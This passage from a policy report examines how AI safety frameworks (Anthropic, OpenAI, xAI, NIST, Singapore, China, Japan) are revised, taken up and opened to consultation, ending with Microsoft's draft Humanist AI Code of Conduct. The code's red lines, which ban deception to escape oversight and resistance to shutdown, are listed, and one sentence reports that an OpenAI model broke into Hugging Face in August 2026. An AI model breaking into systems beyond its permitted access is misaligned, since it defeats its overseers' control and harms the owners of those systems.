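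He proposes that companies list each significant change and its direction. California already requires companies to justify material changes, but a company can write a justification without listing everything it altered. The rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to judge the law, but they show no sign that it has helped so far.

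### Whether frequent revision means keeping pace

The number of versions a framework has gone through is a poor measure of how well it keeps up, although a publisher that issues many versions is often attentive. Anthropic, which has issued nine, added a threshold for AI research in 2024, before many people were worried about it.

Revisions vary widely in size. Zhu found five significant changes among 61 commitments between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, but 86 significant changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. In February 2025, xAI replaced its draft framework after ten days and changed one commitment. A simple count of revisions gives each of these the same weight.

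A new version can also address the problem less well than the old one. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed firm requirements, and whatever the merits of the company's reasons, it would be odd to count that as keeping pace with capabilities.

A regular schedule does not guarantee early coverage. China and Japan both publish once a year, but Japan covered agents 167 days before China, partly because its edition comes out in March. Singapore covered agents first, even though it has not changed its original framework since 2020. It was quick because it wrote a new document when a new type of system appeared.

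A framework keeps pace if someone who uses a new type of system can find advice that fits it, and if the advice becomes stricter where the danger has grown. Singapore's framework does fairly well on the first test and NIST's does badly, at least for agents. OpenAI's rules of August and November 2026 do better on the second test than its 2025 framework, although OpenAI wrote most of those rules only after two incidents.

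### Evidence on uptake

A new version helps only if organisations use it, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Counts of frameworks are easier to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported in a November update that at least 12 AI companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework, over half of them since the start of that year. This is evidence that the idea spread quickly, but not that organisations changed their practices when a framework was revised.

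The OECD's questionnaire gives a rough measure of how quickly organisations take up a new version of a framework. At most 54% of the organisations that had pledged to report on version 2.0 did so in its first four months. These organisations had volunteered and publicly promised to take part, so uptake is probably slower for a framework that companies can follow privately.

Microsoft's reports suggest that a framework's structure can last for years. The risk chapters in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) are headed Map, Measure and Manage, the names of three of NIST's four functions from 2023. In its report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also describes its governance as a programme to map, measure and manage risks. But the headings don't show whether Microsoft adopted NIST's later advice, such as the actions in the Generative AI Profile.

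Laws and contracts probably increase uptake more than publicity does. A company that relies on the defence in the Texas AI law has to keep up with revisions of NIST's profile. A customer could achieve the same by naming the current version in a purchasing contract. Publishers could also easily learn more about uptake. IMDA, for instance, could ask on its feedback form which version a company follows and how long it took to switch.

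### Microsoft's draft code and open consultation

Drafting in private does not reliably save time. Singapore was the first to cover agents and apparently published no draft, but China also drafts in private and took almost eight months longer. NIST is the most open publisher and among the slowest, but its comment periods are not the main reason for the delay.

The two kinds of consultation reveal different faults. Companies that run agents are good at spotting vague advice, as IMDA found. But an outside critic raised an objection about biological weapons with NIST that a company offering a downloadable model would have had little reason to raise. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders can find such faults only after the text has taken effect.

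Microsoft took a more open approach on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* and invited public comment for six weeks. The draft sets rules for how the company's own models should behave, unlike a frontier safety framework, which is a policy for the company itself. It is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that Microsoft plans to revise the text in light of the feedback and use it to guide model development from 2027.

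The draft has red lines that neither customers nor users can override. The models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to escape oversight, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised staff. They must keep to the task they were given. If a model hands part of its work to another agent, that agent must follow safety limits at least as strict and obey the same orders to stop. Microsoft is writing these rules for multi-agent systems before it trains models on the rules, whereas IMDA added most of its advice on such systems four months after its first version.

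Outsiders can improve rules like these. The ban on cyberattacks, for example, covers code that exploits a security flaw. A bank's security team might say that it needs such code to test its own defences, and that criminals will get it from a less careful model. A biosecurity specialist might instead want a red line widened to cover the early steps of weapons research. Microsoft's staff may have thought of both points, but they are more likely to hear the strongest version of each if they ask these experts.

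The six-week delay is modest. It is about a third of the time horizon's doubling time if that is four months, and a fifth if it is seven. NIST allowed a similar period, 45 days, for its preliminary Cyber AI Profile. Microsoft could wait because no model depended on the text yet. OpenAI could not have waited six weeks in August 2026, after its model had broken into Hugging Face. But a company in that position can apply an emergency rule at once and ask for comments afterwards, much as Singapore did with its agentic framework.

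Comments on Microsoft's code closed in late October, and by early December the company appeared not to have published a revised version or a summary of the comments. It has until 2027 to do so, but its record with another document is not encouraging. Zhu was able to compare a company's description of its changes with the actual text for eight revisions. Microsoft's description of the update to its frontier safety framework was the least complete, and did not fully identify 18 of 21 significant changes. If Microsoft publishes the comments and a marked-up copy of the final code, respondents will be able to see whether their comments made any difference.
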